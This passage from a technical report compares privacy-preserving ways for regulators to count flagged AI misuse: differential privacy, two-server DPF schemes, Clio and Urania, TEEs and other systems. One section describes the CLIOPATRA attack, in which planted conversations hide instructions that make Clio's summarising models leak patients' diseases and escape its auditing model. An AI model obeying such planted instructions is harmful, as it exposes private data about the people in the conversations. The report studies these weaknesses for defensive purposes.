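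| Cap per person | Standard deviation of the noise | Published count, about 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 event | 2 | 8 to 16 |
| 3 events | 6 | 0 to 24 |
| 10 events | 20 | −29 to 53 |
| 50 events | 100 | −194 to 218 |

Only the lowest cap, one, leaves a count that is clearly above zero, but the histogram then counts people instead of requests, with each person in one category. If all twelve biological weapon requests came from one person, the count would fall to 1, too small to distinguish from the noise.

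The client also has to decide which event to keep. If someone had forty spam events and one biological weapon event, a random choice would almost always keep spam. The client could instead report each person's most serious event. This would preserve the rare categories but undercount the common ones.

A cap on each account also has a loophole, since someone with five accounts gets five times the allowance.

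Differential privacy can hide one employee in a pooled count of a few hundred requests, but it can't hide a whole firm. In the earlier example, three firms had 120, 45 and 300 malware requests, for a total of 465. To hide one firm's entire contribution, which could be as large as 300, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 600, which is larger than the total.

### Why the gravest categories are the hardest to publish

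The amount of noise depends on how much one person could add to the histogram, so it is the same for a count of 12 as for a count of 67,000. It barely affects the counts for common categories such as fraud, but it can make the counts for rare ones useless.

For suspected help with a biological weapon, a change from zero events to one may be what a regulator most needs to know about. Differential privacy hides that change, because a single event comes from a single person. That person has more to lose from exposure than someone with a flagged spam request, and is easier to identify because so few others share the category.

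A regulator could combine the biological weapons category with the chemical and nuclear ones, or publish it only once a year. At 12 events a month from different people, the yearly count would be 144, and noise with a standard deviation of 2 would hardly affect it. But if the monthly number doubled in February, the public might not find out until the following January.

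## What does it cost to keep the counts current?

If a regulator wants a new histogram every day instead of once a year, the servers have to process each new report and remember which reports they have already counted, and every release either weakens the privacy guarantee or adds noise. Processing the reports is the smallest of these problems unless the list of categories is very long. Most of the running times here are calculations that apply researchers' measurements to the worked example of a million flagged events a month.

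### Adding one more report

A histogram is a sum, so the servers can update it without going back to old reports. Each server expands the key from a new report into one number per category and adds these numbers to its running totals. It can then delete the key. The time each update takes doesn't depend on how many reports are already in the log.

The work does depend on the domain size. To fill in all N categories, a server has to expand N − 1 nodes of the tree, as Xue and colleagues point out, and each expansion is one call to the pseudorandom generator. Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *PREAMBLE*, put the time for one call at 66 nanoseconds on an Apple M2 laptop. At that speed, one processor core at each server would need:

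| Possible categories | Generator calls per report | Time per report | Time for a million reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 1 microsecond | 1 second |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 68 microseconds | 68 seconds |
| 2^20 | about 1 million | 69 milliseconds | 19 hours |
| 2^32 | about 4.3 billion | 4.7 minutes | 9 years |

For a million reports, each server produces 16 million numbers if there are 16 categories and about a trillion if there are 2^20. Even the trillion is manageable, since a 32-core machine could process a month's reports in 36 minutes, or a single core could process each day's reports in 38 minutes. Adding the numbers to the totals takes little extra time, but checking each key adds to the work.

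A watch list avoids the full expansion, because a server follows only one path for each string on the list. With 1,000 strings of 64 bits, that takes at most 64,000 calls per report, or about 70 minutes on one core for a million reports. Expanding a single report over all 2^64 strings would take about 39,000 years.

Each report also requires far more computation from the servers than from the client. A client can make a pair of keys for 2^20 codes with about 40 generator calls, which take less than 3 microseconds, while each server needs 69 milliseconds to expand its key. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that an attacker could overload the servers by uploading many reports that take a lot of computation to process, and suggest that the servers agree on limits, such as a maximum rate of incoming reports. They also suggest processing only a sample of the data when the full computation would take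 too long or use too many resources. With a one-in-ten sample, the estimate for fraud would usually be within about 2% of the true 67,000. The sample would contain only about one event from the biological weapon category, too few to estimate that category's count.

How soon a result is ready depends on the scheme. With Prio3, the servers can process reports as they arrive, so the totals are almost finished when the collector asks for them. With Poplar1, the servers usually have to wait for the collector to choose which prefixes to count, unless everyone has agreed on them beforehand. A fixed watch list would therefore give faster results than a search for heavy hitters.

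### When the list changes

If the regulator decides in June to merge phishing and investment scams into one category, it can add the two old totals together without the original reports. Splitting a category is harder. If the clients reported only "fraud" from January to May, the keys don't distinguish phishing from investment scams, so the clients would have to classify the original prompts again and send new reports.

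Adding a string to a watch list falls between these cases. The old keys contain the information, but the servers have to evaluate them again. Checking a year's 12 million reports for ten new 64-bit strings would take one core about eight and a half minutes, and the keys would take up only 13 GB at each server. The main drawback is that storing the keys for a year would let colluding operators read a year of reports instead of a day's.

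DAP would not allow this second evaluation anyway, because it lets the servers aggregate each report only once, even with a scheme that could safely allow more. Geoghegan and colleagues accept that some applications may benefit from relaxing this rule, but recommend that every party explicitly opt in so that nobody relaxes it by accident.

With up to about a million codes, the servers could avoid the problem by expanding every key fully. Each server would keep its running totals for all the codes, which take 8 MiB per batch, and delete the keys. The servers would reveal only the totals for codes on the current watch list. If the regulator added a code in June, they could reveal that code's total for March without any individual reports. This too would require a change to DAP, which lets the collector collect each batch only once. The approach would suit a classifier's codes better than hashes,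 because 20-bit hashes produce too many accidental matches.

A search for heavy hitters is the hardest to keep current. Suppose a jailbreak has 400 reports in January and 700 in February, and the threshold is 1,000. Each month's search drops the jailbreak's prefix as soon as the prefix's count falls below 1,000. The combined count of 1,100 is above the threshold, but the servers can't find it by adding the two months' results, because neither search counted the complete string. They would have to keep January's keys and search both months together.

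According to Boneh and colleagues, a search takes about nC/τ generator calls for C reports of n bits, where τ is the threshold as a fraction of all reports. For a million 256-bit strings and a threshold of 0.1%, that is 256 billion calls, or 4.7 core-hours before any checks. Searching a full year of reports with the same percentage threshold would take 56 core-hours. Repeating that search every day would take a lot of computation, but it would be possible if the servers kept a year of keys and DAP's rule allowed it.

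### Making the expansion cheaper

Asi and colleagues found that 62 of the 66 nanoseconds per generator call are spent preparing the generator for a new seed, and only 4 producing the output. PREAMBLE therefore stops the tree a few levels early and expands each of the last seeds into a block of numbers. Blocks of 64 cut the servers' time to about a sixteenth. For 2^20 codes, that would reduce a month's work from 19 core-hours to about one.

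This makes the client's key longer, because the final correction now needs 64 numbers instead of one. The key for 2^20 codes grows from 349 bytes to about 756, which seems worthwhile for a developer with a fast connection.

PREAMBLE can also put many non-zero blocks into one key. If a firm had flagged events under 1,000 different codes in a month, each server would need 69 seconds to expand 1,000 ordinary keys. It would need a few milliseconds to expand a single PREAMBLE key, because the number of non-zero blocks barely affects the servers' work. But the PREAMBLE key would be about 2.2 MB, compared with 349 KB for the 1,000 ordinary keys combined.

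In this example, there is also a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance that the client can't fit all the blocks into the key. The client then sends a report of zeros so that the servers can't detect the failure. Asi and colleagues consider this harmless for statistics from many devices. It would be more serious in a misuse count with fifty firms, because one firm's counts for the whole month would be lost. PREAMBLE's proofs that a report is valid also assume that both servers follow the protocol.

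PREAMBLE was designed mainly for training machine learning models on data from phones, where each client sends a long list of numbers. For a list of eight million numbers, it cuts the upload from 64 MB to about 1 MB but adds about 10% more noise. It does this by sending only a random sample of the list's blocks, which would be a bad idea for a misuse report with a single 1, because the sample could miss it.

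Special hardware could also help. Xue and colleagues cite an earlier accelerator that sped up private database lookups about fivefold for 2^20 records. Like histograms, those lookups expand a DPF key over the whole domain, so histograms might speed up by a similar amount.

### Avoiding the long list altogether

Most of the entries in a histogram with a million codes are zero. *Distributed, Private, Sparse Histograms in the Two-Server Model* presents a protocol in which the servers' computation and communication don't depend on the number of codes. In a benchmark for a billion users, it needed 1.08 milliseconds of server computation and 339 bytes of communication per user. At that rate, a month of flagged events would take 18 minutes of server computation.

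The protocol has two drawbacks for counting misuse. It assumes that both servers follow the rules, and its output includes an error that grows with log(1/δ)/ε, where δ is the allowed probability that the privacy limit fails. With the benchmark's settings, log(1/δ)/ε is about 51, ignoring constant factors, so a category with 12 events could easily disappear. Braun, Gascón and colleagues (2024) describe a similar construction that stays secure if one server is dishonest. Balle and colleagues consider both approaches less efficient than Poplar.

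For long prompts, Balle and colleagues search short hashes instead, which also reduces the servers' work. The servers search one bit at a time, and a 1,000-character prompt has about 8,000 bits, compared with 64 for a 64-bit hash.

### Traffic and storage between releases

The servers also have to exchange messages to check the reports, and cloud companies often charge for outgoing data. In *Private Analytics via Streaming, Sketching, and Silently Verifiable Proofs*, Rathee, Zhang and colleagues describe Whisper, a system that nearly eliminates this traffic. The client computes the messages the servers would have exchanged while checking its report and sends them with the report. Each server then calculates its share of a test value that is zero if the report is valid. The servers combine the test values for a whole batch, using random weights so that errors can't cancel out, and exchange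 a single 128-bit number. If the result isn't zero, they test smaller groups until they find the bad reports.

Rathee and colleagues tested Whisper with 100,000 clients, 1% of them malicious, and lists of 1,024 numbers. Each server sent the other 0.2 MB, compared with 415 MB with Prio3, but each client uploaded 303 KB instead of 274 KB. The researchers estimate that Whisper can cut the servers' operating costs by up to two-thirds for some statistics.

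Whisper is even more useful for heavy hitters, because the servers don't have to store every report until the search. They add each report to a "sketch", a small, fixed-size table from which they can estimate the counts of popular strings. In a test with a stream of 1.75 million uploads, Poplar used up the servers' 64 GB of memory and took four days. Whisper took about two hours and had at least a 99.9% chance of finding every heavy hitter.

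This would largely remove the conflict between searching for new jailbreaks and deleting reports early. A January jailbreak with 400 reports would still be in the sketch in February, though nobody would have its keys any more. The disadvantages are that the results are approximate and each upload is 14 to 17 times as large as Poplar's, though still under 500 KB. A million flagged events a month would produce up to 500 GB of uploads.

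Protecting against a dishonest server can take far more computation than the counting itself. *Paras* (Mouris, Piske and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-server histogram protocol that is meant to keep the total correct even if one server cheats, and that works with any number of clients. With 8,192 clients and 128 categories, each server needed 14 milliseconds and 24 KB of communication per client. Expanding a key for 128 categories takes about 8 microseconds at PREAMBLE's speed, so the protection makes the work more than a thousand times slower. A million reports would still take about four hours and 24 GB if the time and communication per client stayed the same. That could be acceptable to a regulator that doesn't trust one of the operators to publish a true total.

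### Remembering what has already been counted

A server must keep a record of which reports it has added to the totals. Otherwise, a dishonest leader could submit one bank's report 5,000 times and see which category rose by 5,000. In DAP, each report has a random ID, and both servers store the IDs they have counted and reject repeats.

These records are small for a single developer. An ID is 16 bytes, so a million reports a month take up 16 MB. If ten million devices report every day to hide which of them had a flagged event, the IDs take up 4.8 GB a month, or about 58 GB a year. Geoghegan and colleagues let the servers discard old IDs, but a server must then reject any report that is too old to check. For example, a server that keeps IDs for three months can't accept a report about an event from four months ago.

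Late reports are a bigger problem when counts are released more often, because the servers reject reports for a batch they have already released. If a reviewer takes three days to confirm each flagged event, a monthly count would leave out only events from the last three days of the month, but a daily count released at midnight would leave out every event.

The regulator could wait four days before releasing each day's histogram. Clients could instead date each report by when the reviewer confirmed it, so the histogram would show when the developer found misuse rather than when it happened. If the leader chooses the batches, a late report can join the next batch. All three options would work, but the regulator has to choose one in advance and tell readers what the dates mean.

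Frequent releases can also leave too few reports in a batch to meet the minimum size. A million reports a month averages about 1,400 an hour, so with a minimum of 1,000, a quiet hour at night might not have enough. The servers would then have to wait for more reports or skip that hour's count.

### Taking back a false flag

A reviewer may also decide after a few weeks that a flagged event was innocent. The servers can't take it out of the total, because they no longer have a record of which numbers came from that report. Under DAP's rules, nobody can remove a report's share from a batch once a server has stored it.

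In principle, the client could send another report with −1 in the same category, but the usual check would reject it because z² and z* would differ. If the category's secret weight is 9, an honest report gives 81 for both, while a report of −1 gives z² = 81 and z* = −81.

It would be simpler to add a second set of categories, such as "fraud, withdrawn" and "malware, withdrawn". A correction would then be an ordinary report with a single 1, and the collector would subtract the withdrawals from the original counts. The number of withdrawals would also show how often reviewers overrule the classifier. But a developer could send false withdrawals to improve its figures, so an auditor would need to check a sample of them.

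Withdrawals also make the count noisier. A wrongly flagged person now affects two published numbers instead of one, so the servers have to double the noise on each to keep epsilon at 1. After the subtraction, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.7 instead of 2. This would hardly affect the fraud category, but a corrected count of 12 would be hard to interpret.

Clients could avoid this by waiting for the review before sending anything. The count would be two or three weeks old, but it would contain fewer false alarms, and each person would still affect only one number. Waiting is probably better for rare categories, where a single false alarm matters most. For common categories, the regulator could publish the classifier's count immediately and estimate the share of false alarms from a sample.

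### How daily releases add up

Suppose the regulator publishes a running total for each category every day, starting on 1 January. Epsilon is 1 for the whole year, each person contributes at most one event during the year, and each server alone adds enough Laplace noise to protect everyone. If the regulator published each total only once, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 2. With daily releases for a year, the amount of noise depends greatly on how the servers add it.

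The worst approach is to add new noise to the entire running total every day. An event from 1 January would then affect all 365 releases, so each release could use only 1/365 of the total epsilon. The standard deviation of the noise in each release would be 2 × 365 = 730.

It is much better to add noise to each day's count of new events and let the collector add up the days. Each event affects only one daily count, so every day can use the full epsilon of 1. The noise from different days partly cancels, so after a year the noise in the running total has a standard deviation of 2 × √365, or about 38. DAP would normally work this way, since it releases each batch once.

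In 2010, two groups, Dwork and colleagues and Chan, Shi and Song, published a method that uses fewer noisy numbers for each running total. The servers add noise to the totals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on, arranged in a binary tree. To get the total for the first seven days, they add three blocks:

- days 1 to 4
- days 5 and 6
- day 7.

With daily noise, the same total would contain seven separate amounts of noise. But every event now belongs to several blocks. A year has nine block sizes, from 1 to 256 days, so each block can use only a ninth of the epsilon, and its noise has a standard deviation of 18. A running total needs at most eight blocks. This happens on day 255, when the total's noise has a standard deviation of 18 × √8, or about 51. On day 365 it needs six, and the standard deviation is about 44.

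For daily releases, the tree is therefore slightly worse than adding up the days, but it becomes better when releases are more frequent. A year has 8,760 hourly releases, and adding them up gives a standard deviation of 2 × √8,760, or about 187. The tree needs 14 block sizes, so the noise on each block has a standard deviation of 28. A running total uses at most 13 blocks, so its standard deviation is at most about 101.

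### Noise that cancels

Newer methods use matrices to represent the same problem and add more carefully chosen noise. Let x be the list of daily counts, and let A be a matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Multiplying A by x gives the list of running totals. One method uses a matrix B for which B × B = A. The first column of B is 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, and each later column is the previous one shifted down by one row.

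The servers draw a list of random numbers z and publish Ax + Bz, which equals B(Bx + z). The privacy guarantee therefore depends only on how well z hides Bx. One event changes Bx by one column of B, and the squares of the numbers in a column add up to at most 2.94 over 365 days. The variance of z must therefore be up to 2.94 times what a single release would require. Multiplying z by B increases the variance by up to the same factor again, so the noise in the published counts has a standard deviation up to 2.94 times that of a single release.

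This method normally uses Gaussian noise, which requires allowing a small chance that the privacy limit fails. If that chance is one in a million, the noise in a single release from two servers has a standard deviation of about 6. The noise in the running total has a standard deviation 2.94 times as large, or about 18. With hourly releases, that factor rises only to 3.96, which gives a standard deviation of about 24.

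| How the servers add noise | Daily releases | Hourly releases |
|---|---|---|
| New noise on every running total | 730 | 17,520 |
| New noise on each period, then added up | 38 | 187 |
| Binary tree, at worst | 51 | 101 |
| Matrix method, with a one-in-a-million allowance | 18 | 24 |

The figures are standard deviations for a running total over one year. The matrix method is clearly the best for running totals, but the allowance makes its guarantee slightly weaker than those of the other three.

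With either the tree or the matrix method, the servers would need to release each day's reports only once. Each server could publish that day's count with noise that partly cancels the previous days' noise, and the collector would add up the days as before. The servers would need software that stores the earlier noise and keeps it secret, because anyone who learned both servers' noise could subtract it.

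In return, the matrix method makes each day's count less accurate, with a standard deviation of about 12, compared with 2 when the noise is new each day. A safety team that wants to spot a sudden rise on Tuesday should use new noise every day. The matrix method suits a regulator that mainly follows the total since January.

### A different schedule for each category

Fraud averages about 2,200 flagged events a day in the worked example, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 hardly affects the count, and the regulator could publish it every hour. Suspected help with a biological weapon averages one event every two or three days, so a daily count would be almost entirely noise.

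The yearly total for this rare category would have a standard deviation of about 7 with twelve monthly releases and 38 with 365 daily ones. Monthly releases seem a sensible compromise between yearly and daily ones, since even the matrix method's standard deviation of 18 is large for a yearly total of 144.

The regulator could run a daily count for common categories and a monthly count for rare ones. Clients would have to report to both, or the choice of count would reveal the type of event. A client with a fraud event would report it to the daily count and send "nothing flagged" to the monthly one, so each event would still affect only one published number.

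All these figures depend on the limit of one event per person per year. To enforce it, the client has to store a record of whether it has already reported an event, but Geoghegan and colleagues don't expect DAP clients to store anything between uploads. If the limit is one event a month, someone with a flagged event every month has a total epsilon of 12 for the year, which is very weak protection. Keeping the yearly epsilon at 1 would require twelve times as much noise on each monthly count. That noise would have a standard deviation of 24, enough to hide a monthly count of 12.

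### Searching a copied log in private

A regulator could also use DPFs for their original purpose, private database lookups. The developer would copy its log of flagged events to two servers, and the regulator would query it. This might help if the regulator wants to keep an investigation secret from the developer. It would not protect the people in the log from the servers, because both servers can read the log.

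Mwaisela, Felber and colleagues (2025), in *IM-PIR*, illustrate a lookup with four records: 00, 10, 01 and 11. The client wants the second record and sends two lists of bits, one to each server:

| | Bits sent | Records selected | XOR of those records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First server | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 00 and 01 | 01 |
| Second server | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 00, 10 and 01 | 11 |

The lists differ only in the second position. The client combines 01 and 11 by XOR and gets 10, the record it requested. Each list looks random on its own. When the log is long, a pair of DPF keys can replace the two lists.

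The servers have to go through the entire log for every query, because skipping a record would reveal that the client hadn't requested it. Mwaisela and colleagues report that a query on a 4 GB database takes about 3 seconds. If each flagged event takes up 1 KB, the log reaches 12 GB after a year, and a query takes about 9 seconds. Looking up 1,000 events one at a time would then take two and a half hours. By contrast, the time needed to add a new report to a histogram doesn't grow over the year.

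A regulator could also count matching entries privately. Suppose the log contains a 64-bit hash of each prompt. The regulator makes a pair of keys for the hash of a new jailbreak, one for each server. Each server evaluates its key at every hash in the log and adds up the results, and the two sums together give the number of matches. For a year's 12 million events, this would take one core about 51 seconds. If the regulator learned about a jailbreak in May, it could still count matches in April's log, which is difficult with private reports. This is possible only because the servers hold the log itself.

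Faster hardware reduces these times without changing how they grow. Mwaisela and colleagues built a system on memory chips that contain small processors, so less data has to travel to the main processor. It handled more than 3.7 times as many queries as a conventional system. They found that reading and combining the records took about ten times as long as expanding the keys, whereas Xue and colleagues say that expansion takes the most time. The length of the records may explain part of the difference, because longer records take longer to read but don't affect the time needed for expansion.

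The two copies must also stay identical as the log grows. If one server has added today's events and the other hasn't, their answers may not combine into a real record. Xue and colleagues warn that a dishonest server could answer from an old copy. The regulator could require both servers to use the same numbered version of the log, such as the one from midnight, and check that the two copies have the same hash before sending a query.

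## When would another method serve better?

A two-server count works only if the client can reduce each event to a category or an exact string. Suppose people start asking chatbots for help with a new kind of rental scam, and everyone words the request differently. Classifiers label all the requests "fraud", and no two prompts have the same hash. The fraud total rises slightly, but neither a watch list nor a search for heavy hitters would reveal the new scam.

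To find out, a person or a program has to read the conversations and describe them. Other methods do much the same counting as the two servers but require trusting someone else, such as a chip maker, a group of other users or a government office.

### Describing misuse in words

Anthropic built a system called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to describe how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how it works:

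1. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each one, such as "what task is the user working on?"
2. The system groups similar answers into clusters and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Claude writes a short description of each remaining cluster.

The system tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. The original paper, *Clio* (2024), reports that the system recovered the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no clusters with private data.

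Outsiders have already used Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams received descriptions and totals but no conversations. Anthropic passed on most of the clusters that described misuse, but withheld or edited those that explained how people had got around its safeguards. The withheld or edited clusters made up less than 5% of each study.

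A regulator would learn much more from a cluster about rental scams than from a rise in the fraud total, but the cluster's size would be a poor measure of how common those scams are. Anthropic strongly advises against using clusters to measure how often a harm occurs. Claude is instructed to favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so the descriptions tend to exaggerate. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. If a scam cluster grew from 4,000 conversations to 5,000, the regulator couldn't tell whether scams had increased or the system had grouped conversations differently. For counts, Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories.

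### How well do Clio's privacy rules hold?

Clio drops small clusters, tells its models to leave out personal details and has another model audit the descriptions. None of these measures carries a formal guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested them on a local copy of Clio, using 100 invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. To do so, the attacker planted conversations that resembled the patient's and contained hidden instructions for the models that write the summaries.

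When the copy of Clio ran on Qwen models, the attack named a disease for 65% of the patients and was almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, it named a disease for 17% and was right every time. Someone guessing from the known facts alone would have been right for 22% of patients, but wouldn't have known which guesses to believe. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attack still succeeded for 2% of patients, but the attacker now knew five symptoms. In one set of tests, 163 summaries gave away a disease, and the auditing model flagged none of them.

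Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but extremely difficult, because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards and the conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, may learn a study's design in advance. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the pilot's clusters and failed, but it worked only from the finished results.

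Sampling makes the attack harder in ordinary studies. A sample of 250,000 from the worked example's billion conversations includes one in 4,000. The attack usually needed 49 planted conversations in the sample, so the attacker would have to send about 196,000, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1 in 4,000 chance of being included. But a misuse study would probably cover every flagged event, so 49 planted conversations could be enough if the classifier flagged them. Clio's safeguards are therefore weaker for misuse studies than for most of the research Anthropic has used it for.

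OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use is closer to a histogram. Its classifiers choose from fixed labels, up to 333 per classifier, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues think this makes it harder to extract free text, though planted conversations might push a rare label over the minimum. They didn't test this.

### Adding a formal guarantee

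*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system with differential privacy. The system adds noise when it forms the clusters and again when it measures their sizes. A model then picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200 for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the cluster descriptions from the most common keywords. That model never sees a conversation, so hidden instructions in one can't make it reveal someone else's secrets.

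The guarantee comes at a high price in detail. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries:

| Approximate total epsilon | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 5 | 8% |

By comparison, a sixteen-category histogram with an epsilon of 1 is off by only about 2 events per category. Describing unknown topics uses far more of the privacy allowance than counting known ones. Model judges preferred Urania's summaries to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but they rated both below 1.4 out of 5 on average, so the preference doesn't mean much.

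Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. At an epsilon of 25, between 15% and 51% of the attack's answers were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At an epsilon of 50, the attack reached 100% with one model. Even a weak formal guarantee protected much better than the auditing model, but neither epsilon would normally count as private.

Google has since applied Urania to 2.1 million real Gemini conversations about making or editing images (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*). The study found about 800 clusters, including one of people asking for pictures in Brazil football shirts, without anyone looking at a prompt or an image. The total epsilon was at most 0.04, far lower than in the earlier tests.

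Random sampling helps explain such a low figure, since an outsider can't tell whether a particular conversation was in the sample. If the sample takes one conversation in 1,000, an analysis with an epsilon of 3.7 on the sample has an epsilon of about 0.04 for the full set. Sampling works well for popular uses, but a sample that small would miss all twelve biological weapon events in the worked example about 99% of the time. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

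Another limitation of Urania for a regulator is that its guarantee covers one conversation, not everything a person has written. Its clusters also change from one dataset to the next, so they don't give comparable totals for a concept such as "rental scam", as Razeghi (2026) points out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*. His alternative fixes the list of concepts in advance, caps each person's contribution and has a model write a report from the noisy totals. A program then checks every number and comparison in the report against those totals. This would suit a regulator that wants a readable monthly summary, but like Urania it relies on a trusted organisation that holds the conversations.

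### Doing the whole count in a TEE

A TEE can remove much of that trust, as in Google's system for the Recorder app. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains what stops Google from doing more with the transcripts than counting their topics.

Each upload comes with a policy that lists the approved programs and fixes the privacy settings. Before sending anything, the phone checks that the policy and the key service's software both appear in a public log, so Google can't secretly give one person's phone a looser policy. The key service tracks how often each upload has contributed to a result. Without this record, Google could repeat the count with new noise each time and average the noise away. Restarting the service to erase the record would also erase the decryption keys.

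Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as covering each user, while Cheu and colleagues treat it as covering each upload. These are equivalent only if each user sends one upload.

For a misuse count, a TEE has several practical advantages over two servers. It doesn't need a second operator. Its software adds noise only once, so at an epsilon of 1 the standard deviation would be about 1.4 instead of 2, and it can work with the text itself. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how TEEs find new words that many people type on Google's phone keyboard, which is a search for heavy hitters without the bit-by-bit method. A similar program could in principle group reworded versions of a jailbreak, which a search of hashes can't do.

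These advantages depend on attestation, the chip's signed report on the program it runs. Google uses AMD chips, in which a separate security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD built in at the factory. Anyone can check the signature against AMD's certificates (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*).

A valid report proves which software started on a genuine chip, but not that the software is free of bugs or back doors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds that the report contains nothing about where the machine is, which matters because someone with physical access can attack the chip. Equipment that costs less than $1,000 can intercept traffic between the processor and its memory, and Intel and AMD both exclude such attacks from the protection they promise.

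Asad and colleagues note an odd consequence for cloud computing, where the design treats a cloud company's software as hostile but trusts the same company not to tamper with its machines. A developer that counted its own customers' misuse could reduce this problem by placing the TEE in another company's data centre.

Attackers don't always need physical access. The timing of a program, the length of its encrypted messages and its pattern of memory use can all reveal something about the data, and Google's system doesn't yet prevent this. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) showed that an attacker could use software alone to forge attestation reports for AMD's first generation of these chips. A regulator should therefore specify which chips a developer may use.

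Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, argue that privacy holds as long as either the chip works as promised or the operator is honest. This resembles the non-collusion assumption but can fail more easily, because a dishonest TEE operator may only need a flaw that someone else has already published, while two server operators have to agree to cheat.

### Letting users' phones unlock the total

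Google's newer approach relies less on the chip. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe a form of encryption that lets a server add up encrypted reports without opening them. It resembles the single-digit example of secret sharing, except that no second server receives the random digits. Each phone uses its random digit as a key, adds it to the true value and sends only the last digit of the result:

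| Phone | True value | Key | Digit sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Last digit of the sum | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The server adds the digits it received and gets 6. If it also receives the sum of the keys, 4, it can subtract to get the total, 2, without seeing any single phone's key. The real protocol uses lattice-based encryption, which is much more complicated. Small committees of phones hold hints that together let the server decrypt the total, with noise already added.

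Google's earlier protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages. In this protocol, each phone sends its report in a single message and serves on a committee only occasionally. The server's software also runs in a TEE. Someone who broke into the TEE would still find only encrypted reports.

Gascón and Raykova say that Android SafetyCore, which helps phones detect unwanted content, will use the protocol to measure how well its classifiers work. This is probably the closest of these systems to a misuse count on people's own devices. It doesn't require finding a second operator, but the committees protect people only if their members are real phones that Google doesn't control. Because the protocol computes sums, a client would presumably have to encrypt one number per category, so a list of a million codes would make its reports very long.

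### Two servers without DPFs

*Nebula* describes another way to find common strings that nobody has listed. It uses two servers that never communicate with each other:

1. The client sends a disguised version of its string to the randomness server and gets back a random-looking value. Clients with the same string end up with the same value, but the server can't tell what the string is or which clients share it.
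2. The client uses this value to encrypt its string and to make a tag. It sends both to the aggregation server, with one share of the decryption key.
3. The aggregation server groups the reports by tag. When a group reaches the threshold, it has enough shares to reconstruct the key and read the string.

Only a random sample of clients reports, which helps provide the privacy guarantee. In a test on US census data with an epsilon of 1, each client needed 0.0036 seconds and 1.6 KB.

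For finding new jailbreaks, Nebula is simpler than Poplar. The servers don't search bit by bit, and the encrypted part of a report can contain the whole prompt, so nobody has to turn a popular hash back into text. But the regulator must set the threshold before clients encrypt anything, and the system can't reveal a count of 12 if the threshold is 1,000. Users can also still defeat it by rewording their prompts.

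Nebula also assumes that clients follow the rules, and its aggregation server can see how many reports share each tag, even when that count is below the threshold. Whoever runs the server could in principle pose as a client, get the tag for a guessed prompt, and check whether anyone had sent that prompt.

### Adding noise before anything leaves the client

With local differential privacy, clients don't have to trust any server, because each client adds enough noise to hide its own answer. Suppose ten million devices report whether they had a flagged event in one category. At an epsilon of 1, each device gives the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. The collector can correct for these known odds, but the corrected count still has a standard deviation of about 3,000, compared with 2 for the two-server method. A fraud count of 67,000 would be usable, but a count of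 12 would be indistinguishable from zero. In a census test, Nebula's histograms were over 88% better than those of existing local systems.

*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) uses the same kind of noise to warn other services about an attack. The software removes personal details from a suspicious prompt and converts its meaning into a long list of numbers. It reduces each number to one bit that records its sign, then flips some of the bits at random to produce a fingerprint. Reworded versions of an attack get similar fingerprints, so another service can search its own logs for close matches.

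In the tests, BinaryShield scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 means no missed or false matches, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older type of fingerprint. In a larger test, BinaryShield matched attacks correctly 79.2% of the time, about 93% as often as a version with no privacy protection.

BinaryShield could help several developers respond to the same jailbreak, which a monthly histogram can't do. But it shares a fingerprint of each prompt instead of a total, and its privacy setting applies to each bit. If a fingerprint has 768 bits and each has an epsilon of 1, the guarantee for the whole prompt could be as weak as an epsilon of 768. The fingerprints are also unsuitable for DPF counting, because their bits are flipped at random, so two copies of the same prompt get different strings.

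### A statistics office with a duty of confidence

A regulator may not need cryptography if the law protects the organisation that does the counting. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *About the Precursor Safety Data Program* (2025) describes a US programme that collects and analyses reports of near misses and equipment failures to help companies prevent accidents. Under the programme, offshore oil and gas companies must report failures of certain safety equipment and can choose to report near misses.

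The industry's safety regulator sponsors this near-miss reporting program, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs it independently. By law, the Bureau may not release identifiable data that companies submit in confidence. A company can therefore report a near miss to the Bureau without giving its regulator a record of its mistakes.

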